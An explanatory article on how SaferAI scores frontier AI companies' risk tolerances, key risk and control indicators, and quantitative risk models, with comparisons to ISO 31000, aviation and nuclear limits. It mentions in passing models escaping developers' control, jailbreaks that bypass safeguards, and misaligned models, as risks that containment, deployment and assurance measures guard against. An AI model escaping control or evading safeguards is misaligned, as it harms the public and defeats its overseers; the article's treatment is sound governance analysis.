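# "Risk analysis and evaluation" in SaferAI's ratings of frontier AI companies

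## What the dimension asks and where it comes from

"Risk analysis and evaluation" is one of four dimensions on which SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the companies that build the most capable AI models. The ratings concern catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or models that escape their developers' control. A company scores well on this dimension if it states how much of this risk it will accept, translates that limit into measurable criteria, and explains why meeting those criteria keeps the risk below the limit.

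*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's most detailed scoring, gives two reasons for putting the limit in writing. A company that states no limit still implies one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it. A written limit also lets outsiders see when the company loosens it.

SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, as Chow (2024) reported in *TIME*. Its founder is a technical expert at ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, and at CEN-CENELEC, their European counterparts, according to the OECD profile *Siméon Campos*. Its head of standardisation supports work on the risk management standard that will accompany the EU's AI Act, according to a second profile, *James Gealy*. The ratings reflect this background in standard-setting by judging AI companies against practices from nuclear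 power and aviation. SaferAI says most other raters develop criteria without an explicit link to such industries.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

SaferAI rates a company's safety framework, its published policy on how it finds, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The 2024 ratings also covered research papers and other public documents. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve safety frameworks in March 2025, under names such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Magic's AGI Readiness Policy. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) defines them all as risk management policies, but Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the best-known frameworks generally neither built on the risk management literature nor cited it.

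Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks first. Most of the others followed from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, a meeting of governments, companies and academics. Sixteen companies agreed there to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and so promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. More companies joined later. By the count of Stelling and colleagues, twelve have delivered and six have not, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among them. (IBM and Samsung, two of the original sixteen, appear on neither list.)

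The commitments, which the policy database AGORA reproduces, already contain the outline of SaferAI's dimension. Each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to explain how it chose them. It also promises to continue with a model only if it judges that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve that, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

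A sentence near the end lets companies define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, so a company can keep its promise without ever putting a number on a risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes what a model can do before it counts as too dangerous. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. For example, it might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. This example limits marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Koessler and colleagues describe capability thresholds as increasingly popular and risk thresholds as more principled.

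SaferAI argues that anyone who sets a capability threshold also implicitly sets a risk threshold. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which presented the first ratings, illustrates this with two people arguing over whether a set of safeguards is good enough for a model with a given capability. One fears a scenario that kills more than a million people. The other puts the chance of it at about 5% and considers that acceptable because inaction looks at least as risky. The argument has moved from the model's capabilities to how likely the scenario is and what likelihood is acceptable, and no capability test can settle the second question.

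The logic seems right, but it does not show that anyone can estimate the 5% well. The post concedes that there is little public work on how to translate a model's capabilities into a level of risk.

### The steps in ISO 31000

Risk managers have long stated the limit first. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, provides sixteen pages of general guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk. ISO reviewed it in 2023 and confirmed it as current.

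An organisation that follows ISO 31000 first sets risk criteria, the standards for judging how significant a risk is. It specifies the amount and type of risk it may or may not take, and decides how it will measure likelihood and consequences. Then it identifies its risks. In risk analysis, it works out the nature of each risk and, where appropriate, its level, which combines the consequences with their likelihood. In risk evaluation, it compares the result with the criteria and decides whether to do nothing, study the risk further or treat it. In risk treatment, it chooses a measure, carries it out, checks whether it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation treats the risk again.

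Take a library that keeps books in a basement near a river (the figures are invented). Its board sets a criterion: flood damage may cost at most €5,000 in an average year. The analysis finds that water gets into the basement about once in twenty years, a 5% chance each year, and that a flood would ruin books worth €400,000. So

level of risk = likelihood × consequence = 0.05 × €400,000 = €20,000 per year.

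That is four times the criterion, so the library has to act. A barrier that stops four floods in five would cut the yearly chance of a flood to 1% and leave a residual risk of €4,000, which meets the criterion. If the barrier stopped only half of them, the residual risk would be €10,000, so the library would have to reduce it further, perhaps by moving books upstairs or giving up the basement.

The board set its €5,000 limit before anyone had priced a barrier. Had it waited, it could have picked a barrier it could afford and declared the remaining risk acceptable. Campos and colleagues think AI companies do roughly this when they choose safeguards without a stated limit.

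ISO does not require analysts to combine likelihood and consequence by multiplying them. Under ISO 31000, an analysis may be qualitative, quantitative or a mixture. ISO 31000 also warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and that a combination of techniques generally helps. SaferAI's preference for numbers therefore goes beyond ISO 31000.

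### How SaferAI rearranged the steps

SaferAI's framework follows the style of ISO risk management but does not apply ISO 31000 clause by clause, and Campos and colleagues do not list that standard in their references. They started from a 2005 review in which Raz and Hillson compared risk management standards and found five steps common to most industries: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. Their definition of risk identification comes from ISO 31010, a companion standard on assessment techniques. They followed the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, in treating governance as a separate function. They also used a method from nuclear power and aviation, tracing accidents step by step, forwards from a first event and backwards from a failure.

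The pieces ended up in different places from where ISO, or Raz and Hillson, had put them:

| Task | ISO 31000 | Raz and Hillson | SaferAI since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Scope, context and criteria | Planning | Risk analysis and evaluation |
| Finding risks | Risk identification | Identification | Risk identification |
| Estimating likelihood and severity | Risk analysis | Analysis | Risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation |
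| Comparing with the limit | Risk evaluation | Analysis | Risk analysis and evaluation (in advance); risk treatment (test results) |
| Reducing the risk | Risk treatment | Treatment | Risk treatment |
| Watching for changes | Monitoring and review | Control and monitoring | Risk treatment |

The first row shows the largest change. Raz and Hillson place acceptable risk under planning, before anyone identifies particular risks. Campos and colleagues moved it to after identification because the limit may take a different form for each kind of harm, such as an amount of money for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons.

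"Risk analysis and evaluation" mostly covers what ISO calls setting criteria, along with making those criteria measurable. The name can mislead readers who know ISO's terms, because ISO uses "evaluation" to mean comparing an estimate with a limit. SaferAI includes part of that here by requiring a company to argue in advance that its safeguards will keep the risk down, but it puts the ongoing comparison of a model's test results with thresholds under risk treatment.

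The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) partly supports holding AI companies to this tradition. It found that safety frameworks often don't state why a company chose its thresholds or how test results translate into severity and likelihood, whereas international standards emphasise justifying one's criteria. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most AI-specific risk standards predate the general-purpose models these companies build, and that the science has not reached a stable consensus. A library can estimate its flood risk from a century of river levels, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks, so the same steps produce much less reliable estimates.

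### Two meanings of "risk tolerance"

SaferAI calls the limit "risk tolerance", and here too its usage departs from ISO's. ISO's *Risk management* (2009), a vocabulary known as Guide 73, defines the term as an organisation's or stakeholder's "readiness to bear the risk after risk treatment in order to achieve its objectives", as reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk tolerance*. ISO has since replaced Guide 73 with ISO 31073, which keeps the definition almost word for word, according to the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022).

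Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as a level of risk that developers commit not to exceed, ideally stated as a probability and a severity per year. ISO uses the term for the readiness of an organisation, or someone with a stake in it, to bear risk for the sake of its own goals. Campos and colleagues instead mean the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They would in principle have government set this level, as regulators do in aviation, and ask companies to set it only because no regulator has.

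SaferAI's "risk tolerance" is closest to what ISO calls a risk criterion, such as the library's €5,000. ISO's "risk appetite", the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain, is also closer to SaferAI's term than ISO's "risk tolerance" is. From here on, "risk tolerance" has SaferAI's meaning.

### From three dimensions to four

The ratings of October 2024 had three dimensions: risk identification, "risk tolerance and analysis", and risk mitigation. SaferAI called the second the most important. SaferAI left out risk governance because governance influences everything else and scoring it separately might count the same thing twice, but said it wanted to address this in the next edition. In 2025 it added risk governance as a fourth dimension, and each dimension now counts for a quarter of the total. It also renamed risk mitigation "risk treatment". "Risk tolerance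 and analysis" became "risk analysis and evaluation", and the requirements for how a company tests its models moved from that dimension to risk treatment.

The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that assesses AI companies, lists the criteria and their weights in its score sheet *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Setting a risk tolerance counts for 35% of the dimension. Four fifths of that depends on whether the company defines a tolerance, and the rest on how it chose that tolerance, for example by consulting the public or regulators.

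The other 65% of the dimension's weight is for putting the tolerance into operation. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, usually a model's score on a test of a dangerous capability. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of bypass attempts that succeed. For the library, the height of the river upstream would be a KRI, and the share of floods that the barrier stops would be a KCI. SaferAI wants each KRI threshold paired with a KCI threshold that the safeguards must meet if the model reaches the KRI threshold. KRIs and KCIs each make up 30% of this part of the dimension.

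The KCIs cover three kinds of safeguards. Containment measures guard against a model being stolen or escaping, and deployment measures guard against harmful use. Assurance measures provide evidence that a model capable of causing serious damage on its own will not do so. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated assurance measures that give strong guarantees for large language models.

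A further 20% depends on whether the company justifies its pairs of thresholds with a risk model. This is a step-by-step account of how an AI capability could lead to harm, in which people can give each step a probability and a severity. The last 20% is for a policy of pausing development when the safeguards fall short. With these weights, a company can earn 52% of the dimension without stating a risk tolerance or modelling any risks, if its indicators and pause policy are good enough.

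## Setting a risk tolerance

A company can state a risk tolerance in three ways. It can describe a scenario it wants to prevent, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid, add a probability to that scenario, or quantify both the probability and the severity of the harm. Campos and colleagues want companies to quantify both in the long term. Because severity is often hard to quantify, they accept a scenario with a probability for now. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

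SaferAI has a separate criterion for each form (2.1.1.1 to 2.1.1.3) and weights them equally. A fully numerical tolerance satisfies all three. A company that only describes scenarios can earn at most a third of the marks for defining a tolerance.

Two smaller criteria cover how the company set its limit. Criterion 2.1.2.1 requires a structured process for gathering public input, and conditions under which the company must consult regulators. Criterion 2.1.2.2 requires the company to justify accepting more risk than industries such as nuclear power or aviation do, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis.

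### One point on a curve

In their glossary, Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Their example is a chance below 1% per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. That is a sensible limit, but it isn't a product. If L is the damage in a given year, it requires that

P(L > $500 million) < 0.01.

This tolerance limits how often damage may exceed $500 million, but not how far it may exceed that amount or how often smaller losses may occur. A model with a 0.9% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would be within the tolerance, although the expected damage would be $900 million a year. A model that reliably caused $400 million of damage every year would also be within it.

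A true product limits the expected loss. Multiplying 1% by $500 million gives

E[L] ≤ $5 million per year,

which rules out both of those models. But a limit of this kind can't distinguish a certain loss of $5 million every year from a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $500 billion. The library's limit of €5,000 in an average year has the same weakness, since it would permit a 1-in-2,000 chance of a €10 million loss. People who worry about catastrophes usually care about exactly this difference.

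Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly set several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for deaths. On a graph of yearly frequency against number of deaths, the pairs form a descending line, and the activity's risk has to stay below it. An AI company could do the same by allowing a 1% yearly chance of damage above $500 million and a 0.01% yearly chance of damage above $50 billion. SaferAI doesn't ask for this in its criteria.

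A numerical risk tolerance must also specify which dangers it covers and whose risk counts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to limit the risk from each of three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million. It later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. For AI, the scope is awkward because the tolerance is supposed to cover all AI systems together, but SaferAI scores companies one at a time. If twelve companies each had a 10% yearly chance of enabling an attack on infrastructure, and those chances were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 72%.

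### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known precedent comes from aviation. In 1988 the FAA set a limit that manufacturers have to meet: the probability of failures "which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" can be at most one in a billion per flight hour. Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of continuous flying. The limit pairs a described scenario with a probability, a form that Campos and colleagues recommend only for the short term.

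The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals for nuclear plants in 1983. According to Koessler and colleagues, it consulted the public and compared nuclear power with coal, the main competing source of electricity. One goal protects individuals living within a mile of a plant, and another protects the population within 50 miles. The commission uses the goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new safety requirements, not to approve or reject individual plants.

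British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under the usual version of this approach, an operator between the two thresholds has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. SaferAI asks companies to set only the upper threshold.

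Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits the paper cites range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A company that wanted to follow the "norms established in other industries" (criterion 2.1.2.2) would have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

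### What the companies wrote

None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had stated a probability of harm that it would accept.

| Company | Scenario (2.1.1.1) | Scenario with probability (2.1.1.2) | Consulting public or regulators (2.1.2.1) | Setting a tolerance, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
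| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| NVIDIA, Naver, Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

All twelve scored 0% on the two criteria missing from the table, a fully numerical tolerance and a justification for departing from other industries' norms. (In their main text, Stelling and colleagues discuss the 10% scores for Meta and OpenAI under the fully numerical form. The table follows their appendix, which has the complete scoring.)

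Meta did best because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each of its risk domains. One is "widespread economic damage" from large-scale fraud and scams, though Meta doesn't say how much damage counts as widespread. SaferAI gave Meta 10% in the next column because its framework says Meta hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. That seems generous, as the hope has no bearing on how much risk Meta will accept.

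OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is much lower, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The lower threshold doesn't make xAI more cautious, because either company could be accepting a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of such harm. OpenAI specifies no acceptable probability, and xAI refers only to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk".

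Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". It explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory. It scored 10% for consultation, the only score above zero, for drawing on research and industry forums, though neither is a public consultation.

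The scores for scenarios need some caution because a list of outcomes to prevent gives only the severity half of a tolerance. Even Meta's 75% does not mean that outsiders know three quarters of what Meta will accept. The criterion also requires a tolerance for each domain that the company covers. xAI lost marks because it counts loss of control among its risks but set no tolerance for it. Meta's framework does not mention loss of control, so it loses marks under risk identification but not here.

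G42's framework, which SaferAI helped write, also contains no probability. Whatever the reason, G42 must have known that SaferAI wanted one.

The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3 in February 2026, after the scoring ended.

### How xAI's score fell

xAI once looked like the exception. In the July 2025 scores that the Future of Life Institute published, it had 90% for its scenarios, 75% for a scenario with a probability and 50% for a fully numerical tolerance. No other company scored above 10% on either of the last two. By the twelve-company study, xAI had dropped to 50%, 0% and 0%.

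In between, xAI replaced its February 2025 draft framework with a final version in August. The scores alone don't show that it deleted a numerical limit, and the July score sheet includes no reasons. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from the draft and list other changes that lowered its scores, but the tolerance is not among them. Their notes also still quote a sentence without a number from the draft, about requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of large-scale violence.

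Some of the drop comes from a change in the scoring criteria. The July criteria called for a tolerance covering most risks, while the later study's criteria called for one covering all risks, which counts against a company with no tolerance for loss of control. Meta's scores also changed, from 90% to 75% for scenarios and from 0% to 10% for probabilities, though Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that updated their frameworks during the analysis.

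xAI's 0% for stating its risk tolerance as a scenario with a probability is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 10%. OpenAI received 10% for quantifying severe harm without giving its probability, and xAI's final framework does the same. xAI publishes figures it calls "risk acceptance criteria", but they limit a model's test results, so SaferAI treats them as key risk indicators.

### The tolerance inside a capability threshold

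SaferAI imagines two people arguing over a 5% chance of more than a million deaths while discussing ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's policy that pairs certain dangerous capabilities with certain safeguards. SaferAI claims that every capability threshold contains an unstated risk tolerance. If so, anyone who approves ASL-3 also approves the 5% chance, even though the policy would read the same if the figure were 0.05%.

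Once someone states the number, other people can compare it with existing safety limits. A 5% chance of a million deaths is 50,000 deaths in expectation. Under the British limits for transporting dangerous substances, which Koessler and colleagues cite, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. If the 5% were a yearly figure (no one in the conversation gives a time period), the event would be 500 times as likely as the one in the British limits and would kill 1,000 times as many people.

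SaferAI suspects that some companies already make such estimates but keep them private because numbers seem unserious. It fears that these companies then rely on a few experts and guess low under competitive pressure.

"Implicit tolerance" is a loose use of the word "tolerance", though. A landlord who has never had the wiring checked exposes tenants to some chance of a fire, but hasn't decided what chance is acceptable. Similarly, every capability threshold implies some level of risk, but the company may not know that level or be willing to defend it. The better argument for writing down a tolerance may be that the company would have to decide on one.

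Koessler and colleagues also argue for a risk tolerance on practical grounds, because a company that lacks a common unit for risk can accept far more of it from one capability than from another without noticing. They also point out that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe rather than how likely it is to do so, which can make thresholds too strict. So stating a tolerance could loosen some safeguards and tighten others.

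### Whether the number should bind

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well enough. Koessler and colleagues raise it even though they support risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare or unforeseen. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company would use its tolerance to help set capability thresholds, and then act mainly on those. If an estimate exceeded the tolerance, the company might have to notify its board or run further tests, but it could keep its plans if it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

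A company bound by a number also has a motive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that uncertainty gives companies plenty of room to do this, and that the resulting estimates would have a "veneer of plausibility". A false figure of 0.3% can reassure people more than an admission that the risk is unknown.

Holden Karnofsky made a related argument in February 2026 about version 3 of Anthropic's policy. According to Stelling and colleagues, he argued that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. The mechanism is probably similar: if a finding would force a company to stop, assessors are under pressure not to reach it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that a company with fixed thresholds could fall behind rivals that go ahead with weaker safeguards.

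SaferAI answers the objection about uncertainty by pointing to the history of nuclear power. It says that early estimates of the risk of reactor accidents were poor, but that making them led experts to publish their methods, invite outside criticism and work with regulators to improve the estimates. SaferAI says this greatly improved reactor safety and the understanding of how reactors fail.

That is a good argument for publishing estimates early, but a weaker one for treating them as binding, because the nuclear industry had a regulator that could check the work, and the US safety goals guide general rules rather than decisions in individual cases. US nuclear practice is close to what Koessler and colleagues propose for AI.

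SaferAI, like Koessler and colleagues, wants companies to turn the tolerance into capability thresholds and safeguards before using it. The two camps disagree about what should happen when a risk estimate exceeds the tolerance. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a level the company has committed not to exceed, while Koessler and colleagues treat it as one consideration among several. While estimates are this poor, Koessler and colleagues have the better case on this point. But their position also requires companies to write the tolerance down, which the twelve companies have not done.

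### Who should choose it

Both groups would prefer governments to choose the number, and Campos and colleagues add that the process should be democratically legitimate. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, because the decision involves judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Most of the people exposed to the risk are not the company's customers or shareholders.

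Benefits are no easier to judge. Shipping regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit justifies a given risk of death, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as a fundamental scientific advance. A regulator that set a limit would still have to check companies' risk estimates against it, and might need to produce its own estimates.

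Existing law leaves much of this open. The EU's AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and that signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

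The California rule could discourage companies from stating a tolerance, because a court could test a promise to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below 1% much more easily than a promise to avoid "severe" risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create legal exposure, but argue that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable in this way.

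## Turning the tolerance into thresholds

Nobody can directly measure a 1% yearly chance of disaster, so SaferAI wants companies to convert their risk tolerance into paired thresholds for KRIs and KCIs. The conversion starts with a risk model, which lists the steps that lead to a harm. For a cyberattack on a large company, the steps might be finding a weakness, getting into the network and installing malware. Experts estimate how likely attackers are to complete each step, with and without help from an AI model. Campos and colleagues would ask them, for example, which hacking task a model would have to solve to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks can serve as a KRI. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, a score on these tasks corresponds to a level of real-world danger.

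The company then picks a KRI threshold and estimates the risk from a model that reaches it. It works out how much of that risk the safeguards must remove to bring the residual risk below the tolerance, which gives the KCI threshold. If a model reaches the KRI threshold and the safeguards fall short of the KCI threshold, the company stops development until the safeguards meet it.

Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a company mostly has to limit capabilities to stay within its tolerance. They recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when commercial pressure to cut corners is lower.

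### Two worked examples

Campos and colleagues illustrate a pair of thresholds with a fictional rule. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the company must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The security levels come from RAND, a US research organisation, and describe which attackers a company could stop from stealing its model.

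The rule is incomplete even as an illustration. Level 3 security makes theft harder, but criminals who can use the model through its public interface don't need to steal it. A fuller version would add a KCI for deployment, such as the number of jailbroken interactions per month (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). Campos and colleagues also concede that current methods make it hard to link a test score to a level of risk.

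The next example is invented, but its arithmetic can be checked. Suppose that forty criminal groups a year try to use a model for a major attack, and that each has a 0.5% chance of causing the harm in question. If the groups are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ ≈ 18% per year.

With a tolerance of 1% per year, each group's chance of success has to fall to about 0.025%. The KCI threshold is therefore safeguards that stop about 95% of the groups that would otherwise succeed. A company whose safeguards stop only 80% would need a lower KRI threshold, set at a capability that gives each group at most about a 0.13% chance without safeguards.

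If the experts' 0.5% estimate were ten times too low, safeguards that stop 95% would leave each group with a 0.25% chance, and the yearly risk would be about 9.5%. The company would pass its safeguard tests and meet its KCI threshold, yet exceed its tolerance almost tenfold. To stay within its tolerance, it would need safeguards that stop about 99.5%.

The 95% also has to be a share of groups rather than of attempts. If one attempt in twenty gets past the safeguards and every group makes twenty independent attempts, 64% of the groups will get through at least once, which leaves a yearly risk of about 12%. Having eighty groups would also roughly double the residual risk. Campos and colleagues want companies to track such changes in the outside world as external KRIs.

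A tolerance may also have to cover several risks. Campos and colleagues compare it to a budget that a company can divide among different capabilities, so a company that focuses on coding might allocate most of it to the risk of cyberattacks. This works only if every risk is measured in the same unit. A company that measures cyber risk in money and biological risk in deaths can't move part of the budget between them without deciding how much money a death is worth.

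### Can anyone estimate these numbers?

Many AI risks have no historical record, so early estimates have to rely heavily on expert judgement, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear plants.

SaferAI has made its most detailed attempt for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each combines four factors:

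expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each one. Small changes at each step therefore compound. In an invented example, if AI raises the chance of completing each of five steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 8%. Errors in the estimates for each step compound in the same way.

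The team first estimated each factor without AI, from past incidents and industry data. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts assessed only one of the nine risk models, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because that model alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper, describes this procedure as a way to reduce overconfidence. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again.

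The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the AI tasks got harder. Experts far from the group's average should arguably give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

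To cover the other risk models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, which human experts also assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times larger. A tenfold error like the one in the invented example is therefore plausible, and the eight risk models without human estimates of AI's effect may understate the risk.

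AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They hope publishing the numbers will show experts exactly where they disagree.

These risk models also cover only part of what SaferAI asks companies to do. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous capabilities, whether by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. They link a KRI to a level of risk but don't show how much risk a safeguard would remove, so nobody could derive a KCI threshold from them yet. Because they estimate expected damage, a company also couldn't use their totals directly to check a limit such as a 1% chance of more than $500 million in damage.

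### What the companies have set

The twelve-company study shows how far the companies' frameworks are from this procedure. Stelling and colleagues scored each part separately:

| Criterion | Highest scores | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| KRI thresholds in words (2.2.1.1) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta: 50% | Google DeepMind: 25% |
| KRI thresholds in numbers (2.2.1.2) | Four companies above 10% | Eight at 10% or below |
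| External KRIs (2.2.1.3) | Google DeepMind: 50% | Meta: 25%; the rest at 10% or below |
| Containment KCIs in words (2.2.2.1.1) | G42: 90% | Google DeepMind, Meta: 75%; OpenAI: 10% |
| Containment KCIs in numbers (2.2.2.1.2) | Google DeepMind: 50% | Only one other company above 0% |
| Deployment KCIs in words (2.2.2.2.1) | OpenAI: 75% | Anthropic: 50%; Meta: 10% |
| Deployment KCIs in numbers (2.2.2.2.2) | None above 10% | |
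| Assurance KCIs (2.2.2.3) | OpenAI: 50% | Google DeepMind: 25%; eight at 0% |
| Proof that the pairs keep risk below the tolerance (2.2.3) | Google DeepMind: 50% | OpenAI, Meta: 25%; nine at 10% or below |
| Pause policy (2.2.4) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI: 50% | The rest at 25% or below |

Most KRI thresholds rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift", with no amount specified. OpenAI's threshold for models that speed up AI research has the clearest number. A model reaches it if it enables an improvement like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace lasts for several months. This is measurable, but OpenAI would only know for certain after months of acceleration, which is late for a warning.

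Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework also gave an example number, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but version 3 refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress. Anthropic still uses a doubling but has had trouble defining it. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and it revised the definition again in July.

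Containment has the best scores, probably because companies can borrow from ordinary information security. G42 describes who should be unable to obtain a model at each capability level, and Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels. OpenAI scored lowest on describing containment thresholds in words because it doesn't state how much containment would be sufficient.

OpenAI's three goals for deployment are to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use, and restrict some access to trusted users. Anthropic's version 2.2 required that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently. Neither sets a numerical threshold. SaferAI would give credit for a rule such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, but as the invented example shows, that figure means little unless the company also specifies how many attempts an attacker gets.

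OpenAI's assurance KCIs describe properties a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but don't specify what measurement would establish them. Low scores for assurance KCIs partly reflect the lack of proven assurance measures.

The proof that threshold pairs keep risk below the tolerance is the most important part, because it connects everything else to the tolerance. Google DeepMind earned its 50% by explaining why certain capabilities need certain security levels. For instance, it argues that thieves could use a stolen model to build even more powerful ones. SaferAI's score looks generous, because this argument supports better security but doesn't show that the remaining risk is below a tolerance, which Google DeepMind has barely defined.

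### Measuring risk against competitors

Several companies have clauses that let them relax their safeguards, or never trigger them, because of what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found references to this kind of marginal risk in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The clauses apply at different stages. Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In SaferAI's terms, this would lower the KCI threshold without changing the KRI threshold. Google DeepMind may lower its security level for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Meta makes the comparison earlier,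 when it asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If another company's model would enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model might never reach the threshold.

(The two studies disagree on when Google DeepMind introduced this. Williams and colleagues find a clause about competitors in version 2, while Stelling and colleagues say that the provision first appeared in version 3.)

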